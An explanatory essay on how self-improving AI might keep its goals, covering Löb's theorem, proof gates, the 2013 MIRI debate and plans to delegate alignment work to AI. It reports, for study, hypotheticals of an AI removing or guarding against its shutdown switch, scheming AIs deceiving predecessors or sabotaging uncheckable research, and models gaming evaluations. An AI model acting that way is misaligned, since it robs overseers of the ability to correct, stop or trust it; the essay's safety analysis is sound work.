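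In return, the system has no rule that leads from "A is assertible" back to A. Weaver shows why with the sentence "this sentence is not assertible". The system proves that the sentence is false, which is harmless by itself. But with a rule from "assertible" to "true", the system could also prove that the sentence is not assertible. This is the sentence itself, so the system would have proved both the sentence and its negation. For similar reasons, Weaver has to drop the assumption that every claim about assertibility is either true or false.

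A successor that also acts on assertibility adds another layer. M can prove only that it is assertible that the safety of the successor's action is assertible, and a third generation adds a third layer. Weaver proves that if the original axioms of arithmetic are true, the system never proves a false sentence of arithmetic to be assertible, however many layers there are. The makers could therefore reasonably let M act on proofs with several layers of assertibility, but they would be relying on their own belief in the original axioms, which M cannot derive from its proofs.

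### Limits on proof length and on introspection

Löb's theorem places no limit on the length of proofs, but a real agent can search only for proofs up to some length. Critch shows that this restriction does not generally avoid the problem. He measures the length of a proof in characters and lets the limit grow with a number k. Suppose a system proves, for every k, that if a sentence has a proof within the limit for k, then the sentence is true. If the limit grows fast enough, the system proves the sentence itself, or, if the sentence mentions k, proves it for every k above some threshold. Critch's proof follows the same steps as Löb's while counting the characters that each step adds. He expects that with an efficient proof checker the limit need only grow faster than the logarithm of k, which grows very slowly.

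With a single fixed limit on proof length, however, an agent can prove "if this sentence has a proof of at most a million characters, it is true", at worst by checking every text up to that length. If it finds a proof, the sentence is true, and if it finds none, the "if" statement holds because its condition is false. But an agent that checked every text would be doing the work it meant to leave to its successor.

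Critch mainly applies the theorem to a case where it helps. Two programs play a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. Each program can read the other's code, and cooperates if it finds a proof, within a length limit, that the other will cooperate. If the limit is high enough, both cooperate, although it may look as if each will wait for the other until both give up. Critch put the question to dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists, and all of them at first got it wrong or gave an invalid argument.

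The agents cooperate because their code makes "if there is a proof that we cooperate, we cooperate" true, and Löb's theorem turns this into a proof that they cooperate. Here the proof causes the cooperation. The same theorem is a problem for an agent that wants to approve its successor, because proving that something is harmless, such as a drug, does not make it harmless.

Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, tries to avoid the problem by giving up fact C. He reads □ as "the agent believes" or "the agent knows". Fact C then becomes positive introspection, the rule that an agent that believes something also believes that it believes it. The most widely used logics of knowledge and belief include this rule or imply it. Ahrenbach shows that once an agent can form sentences about its own beliefs, it ends up knowing every sentence, true or false, in the standard logic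 of knowledge, and believing a contradiction in the standard logic of belief.

Ahrenbach's two replacement logics drop positive introspection, so the derivation stops at line 5. What the agent knows is still true and its beliefs are still consistent, but it does not always know what it knows, which is a fair description of people. An agent that acts on formal proofs cannot make the same change, because fact C holds for any standard proof system as strong as Peano arithmetic. Ahrenbach intends his logics for agents that face an uncertain world, and presents them as complementary to Critch's work on agents that reason mathematically.

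### A fixed outer layer

Programmers have another way around the obstacle. In the reply to Christiano, Fallenstein describes Milawa, a theorem prover that starts with a small verifier, the part of the program that checks proofs. A user can replace it with a verifier that accepts proofs in a more powerful language. The user must first give the old verifier a proof that every theorem the new one accepts also has a proof the old one would accept. The new verifier can then approve a third in the same way.

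Before Milawa replaces its verifier, it has to prove that the old verifier could have accepted anything the new one accepts. This claim compares two programs without asserting that either is sound, and Löb's theorem does not prevent Milawa from proving it. No verifier can change the code that carries out the replacement, and no proof has to establish that this code is trustworthy, because the users have already decided to trust it. The new verifiers make proofs shorter or easier to write, but they add no theorems that the first one could not have reached.

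Fallenstein thinks a small protected layer of this kind, which only people can modify, could probably handle AI systems that help programmers with low-level tasks. But the arrangement seems "very problematic for an AI acting in the world", because it ties the AI to a single architecture and rests on what Fallenstein calls Cartesian assumptions, which treat the reasoner as separate from the world it acts on.

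A theorem prover, which only accepts or rejects proofs, comes close to meeting those assumptions, but the drug company's AI does not. It might write the control software for a laboratory in another building and gradually leave decisions to that software. The software would in effect be a successor, but the outer layer would not have checked it, because the program inside the layer was never replaced. If the AI tried to prove that the laboratory software could be trusted, it would run into Löb's theorem again. The AI might also find a way to alter the computer on which the layer runs.

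Amin (2026), in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, proposes a more flexible version for programs that can rewrite the rules they run by. Anyone, including a language model, may propose a change, but it must come with a proof, which a small trusted "gate" checks before letting the change through. Amin thinks this is becoming practical because proof checkers now work at scale and language models can write proofs for the changes they suggest.

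Her worked example is a tower of interpreters, programs that run other programs. Each interpreter runs the level below it. A program can change the interpreter above it only by passing a gate, which requires a proof, checked by the proof assistant Lean, that everything that already worked will still give the same result. One change gave a meaning to expressions that begin with a number, so that (2 3 4) now produces their product, 24. It passed because older expressions such as (+ 1 2) still produce 3. The gate rejected another change that would have doubled every numerical result.

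Programs can also change a gate's requirements, but only through the gate one level up. This partly answers Fallenstein's complaint about a single architecture, although people still have to trust the proof checker, as Milawa's users trust its outer layer. Amin leaves open how to reason about systems that repeatedly add statements of their own soundness, as in the sequence T₁, T₂, T₃.

Her gate also checks an easier condition than the drug company's would. "Old programs give the same results" is a precise statement about code. To use such a gate for stable self-improvement, the company would have to state "still aims for drugs that work and do no harm" just as precisely, and the AI would have to prove that it holds for a successor built to do things the old version could not.

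## The view that stable self-modification needs its own theory

The Löbian obstacle was never MIRI's main reason for studying self-modification. In a conversation with his critics in October 2013, Yudkowsky said that a real AI might use some approach in which the obstacle never arises, and he gave many of his other reasons for thinking that self-modification needs its own theory.

He and Luke Muehlhauser, MIRI's executive director, spoke with three sceptics: Karnofsky; Jacob Steinhardt, then a graduate student in computer science at Stanford; and Dario Amodei, then a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics at Stanford and later a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic. MIRI (2014) edited and paraphrased the transcript before publishing it with a summary of the disagreements. All five participants approved the summary.

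### Errors in the part that chooses

Yudkowsky asked for less rigour in some parts of an AI than in others. In MIRI's transcript, Amodei asked him about a hypothetical neural network, sold by Google, that sees about as well as a person but whose inner workings nobody can follow. Yudkowsky was "basically happy" to use it as a vision module in an AI that has to be safe, provided that people understood the learning algorithm and the module supplied only beliefs, not decisions. He also did not mind where a proof came from, unless the source was a hostile superintelligence that could escape its confinement.

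He worried about the parts that choose actions, especially those that choose changes to the AI's own code. An error there can alter the system's purpose, and the altered system then makes the next change. He therefore called each self-modification "a potentially critical failure", unlike ordinary learning, which adds information but leaves the algorithms fixed, as when the drug company's AI learns that a compound damages the liver. If the AI instead rewrites the routine that weighs liver damage against benefit, a mistake could make every later version more tolerant of harm.

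Steinhardt thought an AI that fragile would not work in the first place. If it followed whatever policy had done best so far, without any check on robustness, it would fail before it became dangerous. He pointed to the brain, where no single spot makes a decision and the rest keeps working if someone cuts out a part. Yudkowsky agreed that brains can cope with conditions somewhat beyond those that shaped them. But people cannot edit their own code. The two men agreed to put humans at about 2 on a scale of self-modification that runs from 0 for a bacterium to 10 for a superintelligent machine.

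A year later Fallenstein gave a reason to doubt that robustness comes with intelligence. Natural selection is much better than human engineers at producing robust systems, which is why animals can live in cities and trees survive holes in their trunks. People's ability to reason sensibly in strange situations may also come from natural selection, in which case an equally intelligent machine could lack it.

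None of them had evidence about the case in dispute. An injured brain does not go on to redesign itself, so its tolerance of injury is weak evidence about whether errors in self-modification would correct themselves or build up.

### Success before the system becomes far more capable

Steinhardt suspected that Yudkowsky distrusted statistical guarantees altogether. Yudkowsky replied that he trusted them "to do what the guarantee actually says". If 1,000 independent draws from the same barrel all go well, he puts the chance that the next one fails below 1 in 1,000. That is about right, since Laplace's rule of succession gives 1 in 1,002 for someone who began by considering every failure rate equally likely.

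The calculation is valid only if the next draw comes from the same barrel. Yudkowsky thought that an AI's first real-world action after 10,000 simulated trials would not be a draw from the same barrel. He also expected superintelligence to change many conditions that nobody could have varied beforehand.

His example was an AI that seems to want people to be happy but whose goal is to make them smile. At first, it can do that only by making them happy. Once it can produce smiling faces directly, it covers the world with them. This can happen without the AI hiding anything, because at the lower level of ability, an AI that values happiness and one that values smiles behave alike. Even 10,000 successful trials at that level would not distinguish them.

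Amodei objected that such an AI would have a very brittle model of the world. Yudkowsky answered that the AI understood the difference between happiness and smiles perfectly well, and that the programmers had misunderstood its goal. They did not resolve the disagreement, and in MIRI's summary Steinhardt and Amodei still call this class of failure implausible.

Steinhardt's other reply is harder to dismiss. He argued that the world changes all the time, so an AI that could not handle change would never reach superintelligence. Yudkowsky granted that handling everyday change and handling the move to superintelligence are fundamentally similar problems, and said this was the only reason for hope. But he expected far more to change during that move, and he offered to break any architecture Steinhardt would specify. Steinhardt did not specify one, and complained that Yudkowsky's examples all involved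 systems too shallow to reach even subhuman intelligence. The exchange did not settle whether an AI that copes with everyday change would also cope with a large jump in its own abilities.

Soares and Fallenstein describe a 2002 experiment in which Bird and Layzell used a genetic algorithm, a program that improves designs by variation and selection, to make an oscillator, a circuit that produces a repeating signal. Unexpectedly, the algorithm turned the tracks on the circuit board into a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby computers. It would not have found that solution in a simulation that included only the features that seemed relevant. The experiment supports Yudkowsky's warning about simulations, though nothing in it modified its own goal.

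The example of the AI that wants smiles gives people more reason to worry about the goal they start with than to develop a theory of self-modification. The AI has the same goal before and after it becomes more capable, and a perfect method of stable self-improvement would have preserved that goal. The example does apply to successors in one respect, because an AI that judges a new design by the record of earlier ones has the same difficulty as the programmers if the new design can do things that none of the earlier ones could.

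### False beliefs and altered values

Steinhardt asked why an AI's values should be more fragile than its beliefs. Yudkowsky said the difference is whether reality "bites back". If an AI believes that things fall upward, its predictions fail, and the healthy parts of the system can detect the fault. If a cosmic ray flips a bit and makes the AI count evidence for a claim as evidence against it, the AI soon stops working. But if something changes a tenth of its values, no prediction fails, and the other nine tenths receive no signal that anything is wrong.

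Suppose the drug company's AI scores each drug on ten criteria, worth up to 10 points each. During a rewrite, a mistake replaces the criterion of long-term safety with cheapness. With invented scores for two drugs, the result is:

| | Drug A | Drug B |
|---|---|---|
| Nine unchanged criteria | 72 | 78 |
| Long-term safety | 8 | 0 |
| **Total before the change** | **80** | **78** |
| Cheapness | 5 | 9 |
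| **Total after the change** | **77** | **87** |

The AI used to prefer drug A and now prefers drug B, although it still predicts as accurately as before that drug B will do lasting damage. When the damage appears, the AI learns nothing that would make it reconsider. The loss can also be much larger than a tenth. Muehlhauser's example was an AI that gets everything about human values right except consciousness, and so produces a world worth nothing rather than 99% of the ideal. Amodei agreed that this was correct given its assumptions.

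However, the asymmetry arises only after the change. Before it, the AI still cares about long-term safety and has every reason to check that the new version will too, as Christiano's agent would. A wrong approval does more harm because no later experience will prompt the AI to reverse it, but that does not make a wrong approval likely. People who still have the old values may also notice the damage, though this helps only if they can act on it.

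Steinhardt objected that programmers could give an AI a rule for working out its values from evidence, such as what people say and do, instead of writing the values in directly. He and Yudkowsky called such a rule a meta-utility function. The AI's view of what to value would then be one more belief, and a fault that damaged it would probably damage other beliefs too, which the AI would notice. Yudkowsky accepted that evidence could correct values of this kind, but said that programmers would have to build in the connection explicitly. The asymmetry then applies to the rule itself. If a rewrite changes "value what people want" to "value what people say yes to", the AI can still predict people perfectly.

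They then argued about whether an AI would form the right concepts. They used the case of Terri Schiavo, an American woman who spent years in a vegetative state while her family fought in court over her feeding tube, and asked whether she was still a person. Steinhardt, Karnofsky and Amodei thought this was a natural category, but Yudkowsky did not. He argued that an AI trying to predict what people approve of would have to include all the ways of fooling them, since leaving those out would make its predictions worse.

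Steinhardt thought the AI would predict people better if it distinguished their reasons for agreeing, such as careful thought, an emotional appeal or interference with their brains. He thought one of perhaps a thousand such concepts would be what people actually desire. But he granted that the AI might not treat that concept as special, and that someone would have to connect it to the AI's actions. He then doubted that discussing this further was the best use of their time, and they moved on without agreeing whether the AI would have the concept at all.

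Amodei suggested that some dangerous AIs might fail before they can do much harm. An AI trained in a virtual world, for instance, might have badly mistaken assumptions about the real one. If most potentially dangerous AIs fail in this way, the ones that work will tend to be safe. Yudkowsky agreed that working and being safe are correlated, but only because an AI has to work in order to be safe, and he held that an unsafe AI could still work.

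Suppose people try 100 designs, of which 20 work and two of those are safe. The 80 that do not work do not count as safe in Yudkowsky's sense, because nobody can rely on them. Learning that a design works raises the probability that it is safe from 2% to 10%, so working and being safe are correlated, but 90% of the working designs are still unsafe. Amodei's argument required a much larger share of working designs to be safe. Neither he nor Yudkowsky had figures, and errors in an AI's values would not cause the early failures that Amodei was counting on.

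### How the work divides

Steinhardt asked whether making AI safe comes down to finding the right meta-utility function. Yudkowsky expected finding the function to be 10% of the work, and the other 90% to be getting the rest of the AI right so that the function keeps working throughout self-improvement.

These figures are his rough judgement about effort, not probabilities. Later in the conversation he described the 90% as building the AI "to an unusually rigorous standard". That covers much more than checking successors, because the first version also has to reason reliably. Under Christiano's proposal, people would therefore have to do a good deal of the 90% themselves to build an AI that met his definition of a human-level reasoner.

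Karnofsky thought the problem was so hard that people should wait until more advanced AI could help them with it. In MIRI's summary, Yudkowsky replies that researchers might have no time left by then, and that it is unclear whether anyone can build an AI that is both safe and extremely helpful with such problems. Steinhardt was much more excited about the meta-utility problem than about the Löbian obstacle.

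Yudkowsky gave a concrete example of an open problem: designing an agent that keeps its shutdown button as it modifies itself. Suppose an AI wants to build the tallest possible stack of red blocks and has code that shuts it down when a light in the sky comes on. Shutting down would make the stack shorter, so the AI has a reason to leave that code out of its next version.

Steinhardt proposed running the AI on a machine that halts whenever a certain input becomes 1. Yudkowsky answered that halting was a property of the machine, and that the AI would build another machine without it as soon as it could. Steinhardt then proposed that the AI should build the tallest stack it can while always shutting down when the light comes on. Such an AI would keep the shutdown code, but Steinhardt agreed that it would put a hand in the way if it saw someone reaching for the switch. He thought researchers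 should first solve other problems that the full problem depended on, such as how an AI should reason about an environment that it is part of.

Better estimation would not help the block-stacking AI, because it would only see more clearly how many blocks it might lose because of the button. This is the clearest example in the conversation of a problem that good judgement does not solve. Christiano's agent avoids the problem because it has its makers' preferences and would want the button for the same reasons they do. The two sides therefore differ here over whether people can give an AI those preferences. Demski and colleagues argue more generally that designers must both give an AI safe properties at the start and ensure that it will not be motivated to remove its safeguards, whether by modifying itself or by manipulating people.

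### Proof-like reasoning for critical decisions

Amodei asked whether the complexity of AI was a reason to try harder for formal guarantees or to give up on them and think statistically. Muehlhauser compared the task to sending a robot to Mars, for which engineers test some parts, prove properties of others and add spare hardware. Steinhardt thought the comparison was too favorable to formal methods, because Mars is an unusually simple environment: "Space is really nice, because there's not that much stuff."

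Yudkowsky agreed that logic is a poor fit for the outside world. He wanted theorems about how the AI reasons, such as a proof that it can expect a given rewrite to improve its handling of evidence. The AI would still be uncertain about the world, but each rewrite would not add a separate risk of error. He did not believe statistical testing alone could support even 90% confidence in a superintelligence. He thought that if some calculation did support 90%, a little more effort would probably bring it to 99.99999%. Steinhardt was not persuaded, and nobody produced a guarantee of either kind.

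In the 2014 reply to Christiano, Fallenstein described an AI that would use something much like formal proof on the "critical path", where errors would be catastrophic, and looser reasoning elsewhere. If it needed a reliable database program, for example, it could use informed guesses to choose the algorithms, then high-confidence reasoning to make sure that the finished program met its specification.

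The drug company's AI could work the same way. It could guess which method will find promising compounds fastest, since a bad guess would only waste time, but it would require something close to a proof before it rewrote the code that decides which drugs to release. Fallenstein expected two benefits. The AI could be confident that a rewrite preserved important features of its decision-making, and people could be confident that when the AI reported high confidence, it was right. The second benefit matters because a good overall record does not show that an AI judges its successors well.

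The AI would still have to decide which changes are critical. If it used looser reasoning for that, it might treat a dangerous rewrite as routine. Fallenstein did not expect proof-like methods to work for everything that matters. An AI preparing for very large improvements might have to adopt new mathematical axioms or redesign its way of reasoning, and no proof from its old axioms can settle whether it should. For such decisions, Fallenstein thought it would be a very good result to have as much confidence in the AI as in a team of human researchers.

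One commenter on Fallenstein's post, whose position was close to Christiano's, saw no such special role for formal proofs. The commenter argued that the AI only needs to predict the world well, including the AIs it runs. It might predict well in some contexts and badly in this one, but the commenter did not think this especially likely and expected the usual techniques to prevent it. Soares and Fallenstein point out that engineers already use formal methods where they need extreme reliability, as in autopilot software. That is a good precedent for proving things about critical code, but it is much easier to specify an autopilot's behavior than to specify "still has the same goal".

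### Judging a successor without predicting it

In *Vingean Reflection* (2015), Fallenstein and Soares made the difficulty of judging a smarter successor a research subject. They named it after Vernor Vinge, who had stressed how hard it is for people to predict the behaviour of anything smarter than themselves. An agent engages in Vingean reflection when it reasons about such a successor abstractly, without working out each action the successor would take.

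The standard theory of rational choice does not cover agents that improve their own reasoning. One of its usual methods is backward induction, in which an agent works out the best choice in every situation it might face at its last possible decision, then does the same for the decision before, until it reaches the present. An agent that could complete this calculation would know from the start everything its later versions would do. It could learn more about the world, but it could not improve its reasoning. The theory therefore assumes away what Fallenstein and Soares wanted to understand, and a faster computer would not change that.

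People sometimes succeed at this kind of reasoning. The programmers of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, could not predict its moves. If they had been able to, they could have played world-class chess themselves. Yet they knew it was trying to win. Yudkowsky (2016) writes in *Vingean reflection* that this belief was abstract but well justified, because they understood how the program searched through possible games.

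Deep Blue was an easy case, because its programmers could define winning exactly and it could act only on a chessboard. Soares and Fallenstein compare a military drone, which people might be able to verify obeys its rules of engagement, with an artificial general that has to run a whole war. In the 2013 conversation, Yudkowsky mentioned that Deep Blue beat Kasparov without reasoning anything like him. Steinhardt answered that people are confident Deep Blue won't build an army of nanorobots, even though they can't easily follow how it works. Yudkowsky attributed this confidence to Deep Blue being too confined and too weak to reason beyond the board. He added that if safe AI proved much easier than he expected, it would be because AI systems turned out to be easier to understand. Amodei called this the centre of their debate.

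Fallenstein and Soares repeat their 2014 agenda's call to separately check an AI's reasoning about self-modification, unless people know that the AI reasons at least as well as a team of human researchers in every domain. Judging a smarter agent seems to them a different kind of task, but they admit they may be wrong. They want researchers to find out before anyone relies on the answer.

Soares and Fallenstein use chess to illustrate what they hope a theory would provide. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess because moves, unlike the steps of a calculation, do not follow necessarily from what came before. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal player that searches the whole tree of possible games. Nobody could run such a program, but the description showed what practical programs should approximate. Researchers had nothing similar for judging a successor. According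 to MIRI's *New report* (2015), formal proof appeared to be the best available model of abstract reasoning.

The model led to a second difficulty besides the Löbian obstacle, called the procrastination paradox. Suppose an agent has to press a button some day, but any day will do, and it trusts whatever its later self proves. Today it reasons that tomorrow it will either press the button or prove that it will press it later, so the button will get pressed either way. It therefore does nothing today, and it reasons the same way every day after that. *Embedded Agency* (2019) warns more generally that agents that trust their future selves without reason tend to be consistent but untrustworthy, and to put tasks off forever.

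In 2019 the results still covered only limited kinds of agent, such as those that accept any option above a fixed threshold. Demski and colleagues have since sketched basic results for agents that maximise expected utility. In 2013 Yudkowsky acknowledged that self-modification might turn out to be the wrong way to approach AI, and that researchers might instead solve a set of ordinary problems about probability with no obvious relevance to self-modification. He thought this much less likely than the Löbian obstacle being irrelevant. A year later Christiano argued for something very similar.

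## The view that delegation works only if the first AI can be trusted

Christiano's post, and later talks with Yudkowsky and Soares, changed Fallenstein's mind about where the difficulty lies. In the November 2014 reply, Fallenstein accepts that a suitable AI could probably keep a short line of successors on their original goal, but asks how anyone would know that the first AI was suitable. On this third view, people can sensibly delegate the later steps, as Christiano holds, but they still have work to do beforehand, as MIRI holds, because they must judge the first AI themselves.

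### A short chain of supervised improvements

Under the plan, people first build an AI that is as good as they are at mathematical philosophy, which here means questions such as which new axioms to accept or what counts as good reasoning. The AI then improves itself tens of times, until it is perhaps 10 or 100 times as capable. Finally, it invents a way of making decisions that is reliable enough for an intelligence explosion, a longer series of much more radical self-improvements. Fallenstein did not think the method used for the earlier improvements was reliable enough for an intelligence explosion.

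In the second stage, the old version keeps running after it has built a new one. It watches the new version work, including when the new version builds and watches its own successors. It checks the new version's reasoning closely enough to notice mistakes, or thoughts such as "let's deceive my predecessor". If it finds either, it can shut the new version down and fix it.

This requires less foresight than approving a successor in advance. The drug company's AI only has to notice, before the drug goes on sale, that its successor has left liver damage out of a calculation. It does not have to predict that a rewrite will make the successor careless about long-term safety. Fallenstein accepted that this approach could be enough, but suspected that Yudkowsky would not.

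The old version also has to check work as fast as the new version produces it. Suppose each new version does 30% more work in a day, and checking a piece of reasoning takes as long as producing it. On the same hardware, one copy of the old version can check about 77% of its successor's work, and two copies can check all of it. After ten such improvements, a single copy of the original could check only about 7% of the newest version's work, so it would have to rely on the versions in between.

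This checking is why Fallenstein requires a design that people understand. If a program is a tangle of special cases, nobody can be confident that the monitors cover every place where it might be working out how to deceive its predecessor.

### What people would have to know about the first agent

According to Fallenstein, people need justified confidence that the agent really pursues the goal they gave it, and that it will keep reasoning about as well as a team of smart people when it meets surprising problems it hasn't been tested on. An AI that secretly wanted its drugs to pass their trials would fail the first condition. An AI could also want safe drugs but fail the second condition by drawing absurd conclusions when it first considered redesigning its own reasoning.

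Yudkowsky worried mostly about the goal. Christiano agreed that this was the main difficulty but doubted that research on stable self-modification would help much with it. Fallenstein was more hopeful, reasoning that a cleanly designed agent would probably keep its beliefs, methods of reasoning and goals in separate places. Someone could then inspect the design and see that the agent works towards whatever is in the part of its memory labelled "goals".

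The AI systems companies have since built have no such label. A language model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers adjusted during training, so people have to infer its goals largely from what it does. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that standard alignment evaluations recently failed to distinguish the models a company was using from models that researchers had deliberately trained to be misaligned. The first condition now looks harder to meet than Fallenstein expected.

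Fallenstein worried more about the second condition, because nobody can test the agent on the task that matters most. At some point the agent will have to check whether versions three levels down are reasoning well about the AIs that will design the final framework. People could follow some of that reasoning in outline but not in detail. They also cannot test the agent's reliability by running many intelligence explosions and counting how many go well.

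### Whether fifty theorems would be enough

Yudkowsky at first thought that a much simpler test would be enough. Suppose an AI proves fifty interesting theorems, and over the next month leading mathematicians judge the proofs correct and insightful. By Fallenstein's account of their conversation, Yudkowsky expected that an intelligence explosion started by this AI would produce a superintelligence with the AI's original goals, whether good or bad. Fallenstein took his reasoning to be that the work is so difficult and varied that an AI with a serious flaw would probably fail at some part of it. This view was optimistic for Yudkowsky, who had called each self-modification a potentially critical failure.

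Fallenstein answered by naming two kinds of reasoning that proving theorems does not exercise. One is the reasoning an agent needs in an ontological crisis, when it discovers that the concepts defining its goal do not fit the world. For example, the drug company's AI might learn that what doctors call a single disease is dozens of unrelated conditions, some of them hard to distinguish from normal ageing. It would then have to decide what curing the disease means.

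The other example is the reasoning an agent needs when it stops treating itself as separate from the world. A proof remains valid whatever happens to the computer that found it, but an AI acting in the world has to realise that its memory is a physical object in a building, and that an employee or another program could alter it. Fallenstein says that these two examples shifted Yudkowsky's view significantly.

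An AI might also have a flaw that appears too rarely for the test to catch. If it accepts a disastrous philosophical argument once in every 1,000 problems, it has about a 95% chance of getting through fifty theorems without accepting such an argument. Over 5,000 later decisions, it has a more than 99% chance of accepting at least one. Fallenstein also considered a flaw that appears only when a smarter successor suggests a certain thought. People could not include that thought in a test, because nobody would have had it yet.

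Christiano, the commenter in the previous section who thought that an AI only needs to predict the world well, replied that this covers both of Fallenstein's examples. His reply is convincing for the second example, since an AI that overlooks that someone could alter its memory will mispredict its own behaviour. It is less convincing for the ontological crisis. Once the AI knows that the disease is dozens of conditions, it cannot work out which of them it wants to cure by making better predictions. Christiano's agent would settle the question as its makers would, but only because he assumes that it has their preferences.

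Fallenstein also considered the objection that these doubts apply equally to people. According to this objection, evolution did not select humans for mathematical philosophy, so their talent for it must be a by-product of general intelligence, and it would be a strange coincidence if other general reasoners lacked it. If a machine reasons as convincingly as a very smart person on a wide range of tests, it is unclear why we should expect the machine, but not the person, to fail in a strange situation.

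Fallenstein answered with the point about natural selection from the previous section, that people may owe their robustness to evolution and not to intelligence as such. Examiners also have much more evidence about people than about a new kind of AI, for which they have only its own test results. They already know how human minds cope with wars, new countries and new technology.

Fallenstein could nevertheless imagine trusting an AI that met these conditions:

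- Its makers understand how it does philosophy, by finding methods of reasoning that give good results on many problems and then applying them.
- It does as well as a very smart person on varied tests. These include simplified ontological crises, problems in which it is part of the world, and the step from Peano arithmetic to a stronger system with the added axiom that Peano arithmetic is consistent.
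- When its makers plant bad patterns of reasoning in its memory, it works out that they are bad and rejects them.
- It gives sensible answers to thought experiments and questions about AI design, and its makers have reason to think it would act on those answers.
- If it adopts a crazy idea, it can detect the mistake and withdraw the conclusions it drew from it.

The tests depend on the first condition. People who know why an AI passed a test have some reason to expect the same behaviour elsewhere, but if they know only that it passed, it might have done so because it recognised the test. Pistillo and colleagues note that AI models increasingly recognise evaluations and change their behaviour in response, which makes sensible answers to thought experiments weaker evidence than they seemed in 2014. Fallenstein also feared that the real world might differ too much from the tests.

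### Why only the first AI might have to be made safe

If a good first AI can supervise its successors, people may never have to work out how to control an AI far more intelligent than they are. An AI with the right goals has as much reason as its makers to fear a successor with the wrong ones, so it will build a successor only when it knows how to give that successor the right goals. The same reasoning applies to each later version, and a version that can't solve the problem won't build a successor. By induction, every AI in the line is safe if the first one is.

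The induction works only if each version passes on everything the next step requires. Besides having good goals, an AI must judge designs well and recognise when it cannot judge them. Suppose the second version of the drug company's AI has exactly the right goals but slightly overrates its own designs. It may build a harmful third version even if it does no harm itself.

*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, 2026) includes this requirement in its account of how AI might do alignment research. In this account, Agent 0 helps people gather evidence that Agent 1 is not scheming (covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective), Agent 1 does the same for Agent 2, and so on. Before people use Agent 1 for the next round of research, they have to estimate the probability that it is not scheming and whether they will be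 able to judge its research well enough to assess Agent 2.

Good intentions can become distorted when AIs delegate repeatedly. In *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, a summary of Christiano's later work that Christiano endorsed as reasonable, Zhu (2018) considers a well-meaning assistant that delegates to another, and so on through 100 layers. Zhu agrees that the last assistant would by default have a badly distorted idea of what people want. Christiano's later plan was therefore to pass on extreme caution as well as good intentions. Each agent should doubt whether it is helping and ask the agent or person above it when unsure. Christiano calls this property corrigibility.

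Christiano has two intuitions about why corrigibility would survive where a detailed list of values might not. He thinks it has a simple core, which makes it easy to teach, and that it corrects itself, because an agent that worries about being unhelpful will look for ways to become more careful. Zhu reports that Christiano accepts both intuitions may be wrong, and would be far more pessimistic about his plans if they were.

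Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (February 2026) extends the idea from caution to competence. It argues that if the first AIs are aligned, wise and competent enough, they will make their successors more so, and small initial flaws will shrink. Redwood Research calls the range of starting points from which this happens the "Basin of Good Deference". It is fairly confident that something like the basin exists, but says it is unclear how the basin works or how hard it is to reach.

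The same post raises a difficulty for the part of the induction where an AI stops improving. An AI that rightly refuses to build a successor may lack the ability to defend people against other dangers, such as a rival building dangerous AI or terrorists who are close to making a biological weapon. The chain therefore needs AIs that can solve each problem in the time available.

The induction fails at the start if people are wrong about the first AI. A commenter on Clymer's *How might we safely pass the buck to AI* (2025) imagines an AI that plans to carry out six-month tasks safely and then defect when people ask it to create its successor. Its record would be perfect until then. The commenter thinks people might be able to detect such a plan, and that detecting it would be easier than making an AI behave well in conditions very different from its training.

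### The evidence people want before they hand over

AI companies now expect to depend on such a first AI. Anthropic researchers wrote in 2025 that models able to automate much of AI research would also carry out the first important autonomous alignment projects. If those models are well aligned, later work becomes much easier. If not, the company will either lose the use of its best tools or foolishly trust them and miss their sabotage. By August 2026 Anthropic had reported that AI agents outdid experienced researchers' ideas on some safety benchmarks, but this shows skill at the task, and doesn't establish whether the agents could be trusted unsupervised. Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* (2026) comments that handing safety work to AI may be the only solution available and still not be a good one.

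In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), Carlsmith sets a more limited target than complete trust. He wants an AI that can safely do all the thinking involved in alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. Building one should be no harder than building an aligned superintelligence, and people could keep checking its work.

Carlsmith looks for evidence both in the AI's output and in the process that produced it. Someone judging the accuracy of a string theory textbook can work through its claims, or can look into the professors who wrote it and the peer review it received. Evidence about the process matters more as the work becomes harder to check directly. For example, if people can grade physics problems at difficulty levels 1 and 2 but not at level 3, they can train an AI on level 1 and test it on level 2. A good result is some evidence that the AI will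 also do well on level 3.

This is an experimental approach to Fallenstein's second condition, and it depends on the first. A scheming AI could do honest work at level 2 because people can grade it, then sabotage its work at level 3. Carlsmith therefore also wants people to prevent or detect scheming. The remaining option is to get good research out of scheming AIs, which he finds "quite scary".

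He is most hopeful about research that people can check with experiments or mathematics, and would automate that first. The AIs could then help develop better ways of checking conceptual research, which people judge mostly by thinking about the arguments. Fallenstein's agent would have to be good at conceptual work from the start, since its main job is to decide what good reasoning is.

In *How might we safely pass the buck to AI*, Clymer argues that a developer can safely hand a task to AI agents if they are more trustworthy than the staff they would replace and more capable in every respect that matters for the task. The developer could check the agents' ability by working with them for several months, or by leaving a year of safety research out of their training and seeing whether they rediscover it. Clymer expects trustworthiness to be harder to establish. One way is to show that the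 agents are not faking good behaviour and have behaved safely in tests that closely resemble the task.

Comparing AI with staff is useful because people also make mistakes and leak secrets, and waiting for a perfect AI may mean relying on worse human judgement. But an AI could meet Clymer's standard and still be too dangerous if the task is so hard that human researchers would probably fail at it.

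Redwood Research considers a more extreme case, in which AIs do nearly all the safety work and make the strategic decisions, and people cannot stop them. It wants AIs that are not scheming, that accept correction from some group of people, and that do their best even on confusing work nobody can check. It also recommends handing over to AIs only slightly more capable than the task requires, because weaker AIs are easier to supervise and less likely to scheme.

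Redwood Research estimates a greater than 90% chance that such AIs would manage the risks if they had a good enough start, even with only about a month's lead over other dangers. For this estimate, Redwood mostly assumes that people have already dealt with scheming and with AIs that behave differently in tests, and it says that avoiding scheming is a large part of the difficulty.

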